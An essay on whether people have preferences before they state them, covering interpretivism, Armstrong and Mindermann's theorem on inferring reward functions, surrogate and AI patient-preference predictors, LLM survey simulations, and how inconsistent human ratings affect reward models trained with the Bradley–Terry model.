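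Donald Davidson held the related view that an interpreter can't work out a person's desires without knowing her beliefs, or her beliefs without knowing her desires. The economist had the same problem with Tony and the two pizzerias. Davidson thought the interpreter has to work out both at once, and can do so only by assuming that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings. He also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a person believes.

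Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour in a wide range of situations by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A chess player uses it when she expects a computer to protect its queen, although she knows nothing about its program. Dennett accepted that two different interpretations of something's beliefs and desires could predict its behaviour about equally well, and thought there might then be no deeper fact about which was right.

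Interpretivists can say that Ben already prefers a dinner to a skydiving trip, even though he has never compared them. The best explanation of how he behaves around ladders and balconies includes a strong fear of heights, and it would be odd to add that he has no preference about jumping out of a plane. Ana's case depends on how much the interpreter knows. Her travel records show no preference, but Lewis's interpreter also knows the state of her brain and how she would react to a seating plan, and would conclude that she wants the window. With Chloe, one interpreter could say that she wants the first treatment but loses her nerve when a doctor mentions deaths. Another could make equally good sense of her by saying that she wants the second but that talk of survival lulls her into choosing the first.

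### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Interpretivists rely heavily on their principles for choosing between interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little an observer could conclude without such principles. They consider an AI system that watches a person and tries to work out her reward function, R, which gives a score to each action in each situation. People make mistakes, so the system also needs a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and errors. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then a planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour when

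$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose that Ben would refuse every offer that involved heights. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed: refuses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The first explanation is that Ben wants to stay on the ground and acts accordingly. The second is that he would love to jump but always does what he wants least, so an AI system that acted on this explanation would book him the jump. The third is that he wants nothing and just refuses.

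The second explanation is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner, −p, that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

So for every explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another that fits the behaviour equally well but in which she wants the reverse. This is a much worse problem than the familiar one that rescaling a utility function leaves its ranking unchanged. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, which for Chloe would include what she would choose under every wording.

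Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the rewards gives the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who had the policy could build any of the three pairs in the table with a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

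The explanation Ben's friends would give is probably more complicated. They would say that he usually acts on what he wants but sometimes slips, and they would have to specify when and by how much. For example, Ariely and colleagues found that an irrelevant number changed what students would pay for chocolates and wine. A full account of one student's wants would have to separate the number's effect on her offer from the effect of her liking for chocolate. Even if simplicity somehow led us to the friends' explanation, its twin with the opposite rewards would be about as simple.

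A weakness of this argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the friends' explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language should be able to express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the odd ones. Their evidence is that people's judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so no short formula seems to produce them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length would not remove the problem.

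They conclude that an AI system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't learn these from observation alone. People must already share many of them, since we usually agree about when someone is angry, or too drunk to know what is good for him.

### Not knowing a want and not having one

The theorem shows that even if a person has a true reward function, we can't pick it out from the alternatives using only their behaviour. So there may still be a fact about what Ben wants, even if his behaviour can't tell us what it is.

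Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which other evidence could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has such a strong hand that only one pair of hidden cards would let him win, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Suppose she is following a computer program. If it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it calculates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants to lose to him. Both programs make her call here, but someone who could read her program could tell which outcome she wants.

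Different accounts of preference therefore interpret the theorem differently. A functionalist can say there is a fact about what Ben wants, because he refuses out of fear rather than a frustrated love of jumping. For a revealed preference theorist, the pattern in his choices is the preference, and the three pairs are only three ways of describing it. An interpretivist would say the anti-rational explanation was never a serious candidate, because attributing wants to people partly involves making sense of them. Lewis anticipated something like this when he wrote that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations both satisfied all his principles perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles.

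The theorem also applies equally to Ana, Ben and Chloe, so it can't be the reason that Chloe lacks a preference. If we assume that people usually act on what they want, we rule out the strange planners, but three explanations of Chloe's choices remain. She may prefer the first treatment and make a mistake when she hears about deaths, prefer the second and make a mistake when she hears about survival, or prefer neither and follow the wording. To choose the third explanation, we have to rely on facts besides her choices, namely that she has never compared the treatments and has no other attitude that would make one of the choices a mistake.

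### Reading preferences from mental models

If behaviour isn't enough, an AI system might look at what goes on in people's heads, an idea Armstrong develops in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People often imagine situations and label some of the outcomes as better or worse. Armstrong calls the imagined situation together with its label a proto-preference, and proposes to build a person's preferences out of these. He would then adjust the result using the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. This avoids the theorem because two people who behave identically can have different mental models. It still needs the normative assumption that these labels should count as wants.

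Armstrong also suggests a shortcut, which is that an AI system could copy how people work out what others want, since they are fairly good at it and do it in similar ways. At one point he goes further and says that human values don't exist in the world to be learned, whereas people's models of each other's values do. This is close to interpretivism, with ordinary people as the interpreters. A reader objected that he wouldn't want an AI to act on his current view of what someone else values, because he might be misinformed or reasoning badly. That is a good objection to treating any actual person's interpretation as final. Lewis avoids it by imagining an interpreter who knows all the physical facts.

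The reader also argued that Armstrong had only moved the problem, because nobody can read a mental model off a brain without assumptions about which activity is the model and which is the label. For example, when one person imagines what another wants, her brain contains a labeled model of his wants, but these aren't her own wants. The shortcut has the same problem, since people's methods of interpreting each other are also brain processes that someone would have to identify. Armstrong agreed that extracting those methods is no easier than extracting the proto-preferences, but he doesn't think either task is impossible. The reader doubted that neuroscientists could do it within ten years, though he still called it the approach to value learning he was most optimistic about.

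Under Armstrong's definition, Ana prefers the window seat because she has often pictured it and judged it better. Ben has no mental model of a skydiving trip, so strictly he has only proto-preferences about heights, and someone who follows Audi would describe him the same way. Chloe has no label on either treatment until the doctor speaks. The definition is useful because it separates these cases without relying on predictions of what each person will choose, even if nobody can yet apply it by examining a brain.

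### How well surrogates predict patients' choices

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, someone else, usually a close relative, has to make medical decisions for her. In many countries this surrogate has to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she were able to, and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

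Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies of how well surrogates predict what patients want in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so the studies used competent people and imaginary situations. A typical question described a stroke that had left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient said whether she would want a given treatment, and the surrogate separately predicted her answer. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 scenarios.

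Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68 per cent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they were more accurate when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79 per cent) than when it involved dementia (58 per cent). One-off informal conversations about the patient's wishes didn't improve their accuracy. Other studies suggest that conversation can help. In one described in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss her values with a researcher.

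A percentage like this can be misleading if most patients want the same thing. In a later study of imaginary strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

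Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect by chance. Surrogates also said "yes" for 97.5 per cent of patients. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would have matched the patients in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 per cent, of cases. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18,$$

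where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. These surrogates mostly knew what patients in general want and added little about the person they were representing.

Some of their errors may have occurred because the patient didn't yet have a preference to know. If a patient has never thought about life on a ventilator and settles on an answer as she reads the question, her husband can know her very well and still guess wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. The percentage alone doesn't show whether those patients had firm preferences that changed or never had firm ones.

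### Patient preference predictors

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping surrogates with a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, experiences and values, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient would want, based on the answers of people like her.

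Critics objected that a prediction like this isn't really about the patient, and that even an accurate one might fail to respect her as someone who had her own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained further on material from the patient. This could include her emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires, or her choices in games where she trades one medical outcome against another. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strong and certain her preferences were. For example, most young women might not want tube feeding in a permanent vegetative state, but one woman's writing could suggest that she would.

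In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model learned about individuals rather than about the most common answer. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, an older language model, was right about 70 per cent of the time for 50 artificial patients. The researchers generated these patients' answers from those of real people with a history of cancer.

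*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) is the same group's reply to their critics. They have not yet finished a detailed prototype of their own. They also admit that nobody could fully check a prediction about an unconscious patient, who may have left no record of her views and may die without being able to comment. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. They recommend testing predictors on competent people with imaginary cases, as researchers have tested surrogates, and on people about to lose capacity.

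This test is a sensible way to compare a predictor with a surrogate, but both could do well on it by forecasting answers that patients form only when researchers ask. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, the hypothesis behind increasingly personalised predictors is that more detailed data will bring us closer to patients' "true, albeit often unknown" preferences. That is a reasonable hope for a patient like Ana. More data would help us understand how Chloe reacts to wording, but she may have no true preference for the estimates to approach.

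Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient has left good evidence of what she wants, doctors and relatives don't need the predictor, and if she hasn't, the predictor has nothing personal to work with. But it seems a predictor could still help in the first case, because evidence can exist without anyone having put it together. Ben might have complained about a balcony in one email and explained in another why he left a climbing trip early. Together these emails are good evidence about whether he would want to skydive, though neither mentions it. The dilemma is harder to escape when a patient's writing reveals only general values, such as a wish for a long life and a fear of dying in surgery, and her choice depends on how she would weigh them.

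### Simulated respondents and repeat answers

Researchers have tested similar predictions on a much wider range of questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered surveys, played games for money and took part in experiments. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again, so the researchers could compare how closely the model matched people's answers with how closely people matched their own earlier answers.

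The table shows how often different methods matched a participant's first answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers didn't give the model the answers it had to predict, and they didn't score questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
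| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics was barely better than assuming that she was typical, but what she said about herself helped much more. The simulation based on demographics agreed more often with a generic simulation of no particular person (75 per cent) than with the person it was meant to represent (61 per cent). Simulations based on the interview and survey agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. They had therefore captured something about individuals, which the surrogates in the stroke study mostly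 had not.

In an earlier, often quoted result from this project, the simulations reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants did themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes this accurately, but Earp and colleagues cite it as an accuracy of about 85 per cent, when it is the ratio of the simulations' accuracy to the participants' own. In the newer version, the interview simulation matched 69.4 per cent of answers, which is 87 per cent of the 79.5 per cent that participants matched themselves.

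A predictor can match people's answers more often than people match their own answers when asked again. Suppose a woman has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer one time in ten by accident. If she is asked twice, her answers will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A predictor that knew her real opinion would match her first answer with probability 0.9. A score above people's own consistency would be some evidence that they have settled opinions but sometimes report them wrongly.

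The opposite problem, that consistent answers can look like existing preferences, is more serious for unexpressed wants. Participants see the same question twice, with the same wording. If Chloe read about survival rates both times, she would choose the first treatment twice, and a model that predicted her answer would seem to have found a firm preference. Repeating a question can show that a person's answers are unstable, but stable answers don't show that she had a view before she first saw the question.

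Some correct answers in Park and colleagues' study did not involve inferring a want. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. In one example, a participant mentions being a full-time student, and the model infers that he probably has no supervisor at work. That is a good inference, but it is about his circumstances rather than what he wants.

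The simulations were less accurate when people had to act. In five economic games about sharing, trust and cooperation, the model's predictions differed from people's choices by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had only demographic facts, and by 0.29 when it had the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The model predicted that people would try to maximise their own gain more than they did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake.

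Other recent studies also find that groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a simulation correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time. A system could do this well without knowing what any particular person wants. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that giving language models richer descriptions of people does not make them faithful to individuals. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a short paragraph written by the participant helped no more than demographic facts, but not their finding that full interviews did help.

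How a system uses the evidence also matters. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and asked them to predict the person's other decisions. The examples barely helped. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent in a version that allowed for indecision. The decisions therefore contained a usable pattern that the language models missed.

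### What a correct prediction shows

Suppose a system correctly predicts that Ana would take the window seat. If it predicts this only because most passengers like windows, it would have predicted the same for a passenger who wanted the aisle but had never said so. The prediction is correct, but it doesn't depend on what Ana herself wants. It would be better evidence that the system had found her want if it depended on something connected with that want, such as an interview in which she described watching the coast from a train. In either case, she had the want before anyone made the prediction.

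A system that has read Ben's emails can predict that he would refuse the trip however it was described to him. The system has detected a fear he already has and predicted a refusal he hasn't yet made. Whether it has also detected a preference depends on whether preferences have to be judgements, which more accurate predictions couldn't settle.

A system could predict Chloe's every answer correctly and still find no preference between the treatments, as could a doctor who knew how she reacts to wording. A careless designer might never notice this if every survey used to train and test the system quoted survival rates, because the system would predict the first treatment with confidence and score well. The designer could catch the problem by having the system make a prediction under each accurate wording and report when the predictions differ.

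If Chloe were unconscious, her surrogate would find that what she would have chosen depends on how the options are worded, so substituted judgement can't select a treatment for her. The surrogate can still truthfully say that Chloe would want to be treated and to live a long time, and that she would dread dying in hospital. But the surrogate and Chloe's doctors would have to choose between the two treatments themselves, on other grounds, such as which is medically safer for her.

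## What human preference data measures in AI training

A designer can discover that Chloe has no settled preference by comparing a system's predictions under each wording. Developers who train language models on human judgements can seldom make such a comparison, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Raters with very different states of mind can also lead a reward model to exactly the same scores.

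### From a choice rate to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a positive strength. The chance that a person chooses x over y is x's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an option three times as strong as its rival wins three quarters of the time. Lambert shows how this becomes the usual formula for reward models. If each strength is $e^r$, where r is the option's reward, then

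$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r_x}}{e^{r_x}+e^{r_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x-r_y)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A choice rate of 75 per cent means a lead of about 1.1 because

$$r_x - r_y = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1.$$

Training finds this number by reducing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is $-\ln P$, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. If three in four raters choose x, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.56, when the model gives x a probability of 75 per cent. It is about 0.69 at 50 per cent and about 0.65 at 90 per cent.

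The difference in reward therefore depends on how often raters choose one answer over the other, not on how much they care. If every rater slightly prefers an answer with one fewer typo and always chooses it, a larger difference always means a smaller penalty, so the formula sets no limit on the difference. If raters care deeply about a pair of answers but split three to one, the difference is only 1.1.

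### Three groups of raters with the same choice rate

Suppose raters compare two replies to a man with a bad business plan, one blunt and one gentle. At least three kinds of group would favour the blunt reply 75 per cent of the time:

- Firm raters who disagree: three quarters of them always want the blunt reply, and the rest always want the gentle one.
- Raters who share a preference but slip: all of them want the blunt reply, but each picks the wrong one a quarter of the time, at random.
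- Unsettled raters swayed by wording: if the question is which reply is better, they all pick the blunt one, because its useful advice stands out. If the question is which reply is worse, they all reject the blunt one, because its harshness stands out. Three quarters of them get the question about which is better.

The reward model learns a difference of 1.1 from any of these groups, but a developer should respond to each differently. If the raters have firm preferences that differ, a chatbot that is always blunt will displease the same quarter of people every time, so it might be better to ask users which style they want. If the raters share a preference but sometimes choose the other reply by mistake, bluntness suits everyone. If the wording sways them, the difference depends on how the developer phrased the question, and it would have been −1.1 if three quarters of the raters had been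 asked which reply is worse.

The developer could tell these groups apart by asking the same people again. The table shows how often a rater would favour the same reply both times.

| | Same wording again | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Firm raters who disagree | 100% | 100% |
| Shared preference with random slips | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Unsettled raters swayed by wording | 100% | 0% |

A rater who slips a quarter of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.625, which is the chance of being right twice (0.75²) plus the chance of being wrong twice (0.25²). Repeating the same words would expose slips but not the effects of wording, so the developer has to change the wording and choose the new version deliberately. If she drew it at random each time, in the same proportions as before, raters swayed by wording would also match their earlier answers 62.5 per cent of the time and would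 seem only to be slipping.

Even the full test can't show what raters think they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each rater could answer consistently every time, in any wording, and the three might still disagree about the word rather than the replies. The developer would have to ask them how they understood the question to find out.

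### Converse's non-attitudes

Political scientists ran into a similar problem in opinion surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion, a phenomenon now known as non-attitudes. Jon Krosnick later suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an answer can greatly change the pattern of responses.

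A non-attitude differs from a constructed preference like Chloe's. The doctor's wording affects which of the things Chloe cares about weighs more in her decision, so her answers change in a predictable direction. Someone with a non-attitude has no relevant concerns for the wording to influence, so their answers should scatter. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. A vague question could also produce scattered answers from people who have opinions but understand the question differently each time.

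Non-attitudes can also produce a choice rate of 75 per cent. If half the raters firmly want the blunt reply and the other half have no view and pick at random, the first half contribute 50 percentage points to the blunt reply's total and the second half contribute 25. If the raters were asked once more, 75 per cent would repeat their earlier answer. Asking several more times would show that the group is mixed, because half the raters would choose the blunt reply every time and the others would each choose it about half the time.

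### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many backgrounds scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

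In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same similarity threshold on a pool of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 54.9 per cent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

These rates probably overstate how unsettled the raters were. The researchers matched the PRISM pairs by the user's request, so some pairs contain different answers to the same request, and a person with firm tastes may well score those differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical requests, but only 65 of these also had identical answers. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 pairs of ratings were for requests that the researchers thought were not equally harmful.

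For a stricter test, they kept only the PRISM cases in which the request, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
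| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by considering, among other things, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, whether reasonable standards conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They could not think of a preference that would lead someone to give the same greeting 10 points one time and 100 another. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so they supposed that the rater had noticed different qualities each time. They attributed the 47 for the repeated question to careless reading.

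The 44 cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to exactly the same thing. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The 57 per cent that looked like non-attitudes (25 of 44) is therefore a share of these inconsistencies, not of all ratings.

The categories also depend heavily on judgement. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other pleasantries as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that their categories track something real. But they had used the type of content to help decide the category, so the pattern partly results from their method. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look the same.

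Another way to understand the "Hello" ratings is to compare them with the prices Ariely's students offered. The students knew they preferred the keyboard to the trackball, but an arbitrary number could still shift what they would pay for either. The person who scored the greeting may have had no idea what number it deserved, yet would have preferred it to an insult every time. Arbitrary scores would be a serious problem for a reward model trained on them, but less of a problem for one trained on choices between two answers.

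### The reworded requests

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. Across 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8 per cent differed by 15 points or less, and 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30. The results varied a lot between the three:

| Pair of requests | Average ratings | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
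| Public facts about the education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to look for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave 100 to one version of the reactor request and 0 to the other.

The average reactor rating fell by 15 points from one version to the other, which fits the idea that wording sways people. But one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, so some raters may reasonably have thought they were different requests. The Goldman Sachs requests are different questions, since one is about senior executives in general and the other is about the chief executive.

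The app ratings look less like Chloe's case. More than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the averages hardly moved, so the wording did not push people in a common direction. Either different people reacted to it in opposite ways, or many of the changes were random. If the raters had also scored an identical request twice, we could compare how much their scores varied with and without a change in wording. PluriHarms includes only rewordings, and the analysis of PRISM uses only repeats, so we can't separate slips from the effects of wording in either one.

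### The harm verdicts that change

The paper claims that for 18.6 per cent of requests, leaving out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which does not involve repeated questions. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variation in her ratings within a theme by the variation across randomly chosen requests, and counted her as inconsistent if the ratio was high.

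A high ratio is weak evidence that someone lacks preferences, since requests within a theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 95 to a request for help with stalking has a high ratio because she notices that difference.

The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but if the halves were the same size and rated the same requests, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

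Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, but strict raters may just look stable. Someone who scores nearly every request about self-harm close to 100 has little room to vary within that theme, even if she gives low scores to harmless requests elsewhere.

The researchers reached the verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters at random and taking the majority's view, counting a rating above 50 as a judgement that the request was harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed for 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent, or compare them with the effect of dropping half the raters at random, which would also reverse some close verdicts. The result is a good reason to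 worry about relying on five raters, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters had no real views.

The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. Either way, they recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For a project that pays for 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

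### Repeated choices about kidney patients

A larger experiment avoids selecting only inconsistent answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The order of the details and the positions of the patients changed at random, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

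People departed from their own more common answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34 per cent of the time if shown the choice six times, and 38 per cent if shown it ten times. So people were generally not guessing, although some may have been.

Answers were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight details, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided. People who took longer to answer were also slightly less consistent, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. The researchers then trained a separate Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent.

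Some people relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so developers would also need people's reasons. The experiment included no reworded questions, so it couldn't detect the effects of wording.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

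The Bradley–Terry model implies that people will be less consistent when two options have similar scores. Benavoli and colleagues give another reason for inconsistent answers. They prove that when a rational person is forced to choose, a gap in their preferences can look like random error.

In their proof, the person has two utility functions. When she has to choose, she combines them into one score, but the weight she gives each function varies a little from one decision to the next. We can follow the proof with the renter who had no preference between flat A-plus and flat B:

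1. The space function puts flat B ahead by 1, and the commute function puts flat A-plus ahead by 2.
2. If she gives space a weight of w and the commute a weight of 1 − w, the combined lead of A-plus is 2(1 − w) − w, or 2 − 3w.
3. She therefore picks A-plus whenever w is less than 2/3.
4. Suppose that w averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. It will be below 2/3 about 75 per cent of the time.

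A reward model trained on her choices would again learn a difference of about 1.1. In general, if x leads y by $d_1$ on one function and by $d_2$ on the other, and the weight on the first function has mean t and standard deviation τ, then

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The top of the fraction is x's average lead, and the bottom measures how much the lead varies. For a person with one utility function who makes random errors, the formula has the same form, but the top is x's real lead and the bottom is the typical size of her errors. For the renter, the average lead of A-plus is 0.2 and the variation is 0.3. She has no preference between the flats, so neither choice is a mistake, but a system that assumes she has one utility function would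 conclude that she slightly prefers A-plus and picks the wrong flat a quarter of the time.

With enough repeated choices, a more careful system could learn that the renter's inconsistency depends on trade-offs. She never hesitates between A-plus and flat A, because A-plus is better by 1 on both functions and the weights make no difference. Her apparent errors occur only when the functions disagree. Keswani's results fit this pattern, but they would also fit a single ranking in which the hard choices were nearly tied.

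The proof assumes that people settle such choices by mixing utility functions with varying weights. Benavoli and colleagues say that other mechanisms have the same effect, such as first ruling out options that are worse in every way and then choosing partly at random among the rest. But if the renter always took the cheaper flat when she couldn't decide, her choices would be consistent, and the system would infer a firm preference. Forcing a choice can therefore make a gap in someone's preferences look like a mistake or a settled want. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the options.

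### Reward models that allow for disagreement and gaps

In 2024 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. A blunt reply, for example, could have a high score for most people and a low one for the rest. This is more informative than a single average when raters with firm preferences disagree.

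Raters swayed by the question's wording could also produce a wide range of scores. If each person judges one pair once, and the developer keeps no record of the wording, their data are identical to data from raters with firm preferences, and no model can separate the two groups. Having each person judge many pairs would help, because firm raters who like bluntness should like it in other replies too, whereas a swayed rater would favour it only when the question encouraged her to. But Ghafouri and colleagues object that developers who use distributional or personalised models still assume that there are preferences to represent.

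Another approach gives raters more possible answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) extend the Bradley–Terry model so that a rater can prefer either option, be indifferent, or call the two incomparable. They note that developers commonly discard incomparable pairs. A model trained without those pairs still scores their options, based on what it learned from easier comparisons, so its scores hide the fact that raters found the options incomparable.

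Their model calculates x's lead over y on each objective. The score for preferring x is half the sum of these leads, and the score for preferring y is its negative. The score for indifference is a constant. The score for incomparability rises as the leads become more unequal. The model turns these four scores into probabilities. The table applies the model to the renter's flats, using illustrative constants and rounded figures.

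| Answer | A-plus against B | A-plus against A |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A-plus | 13% | 47% |
| Prefers the other flat | 5% | 6% |
| Indifferent | 13% | 29% |
| Cannot compare | 68% | 17% |

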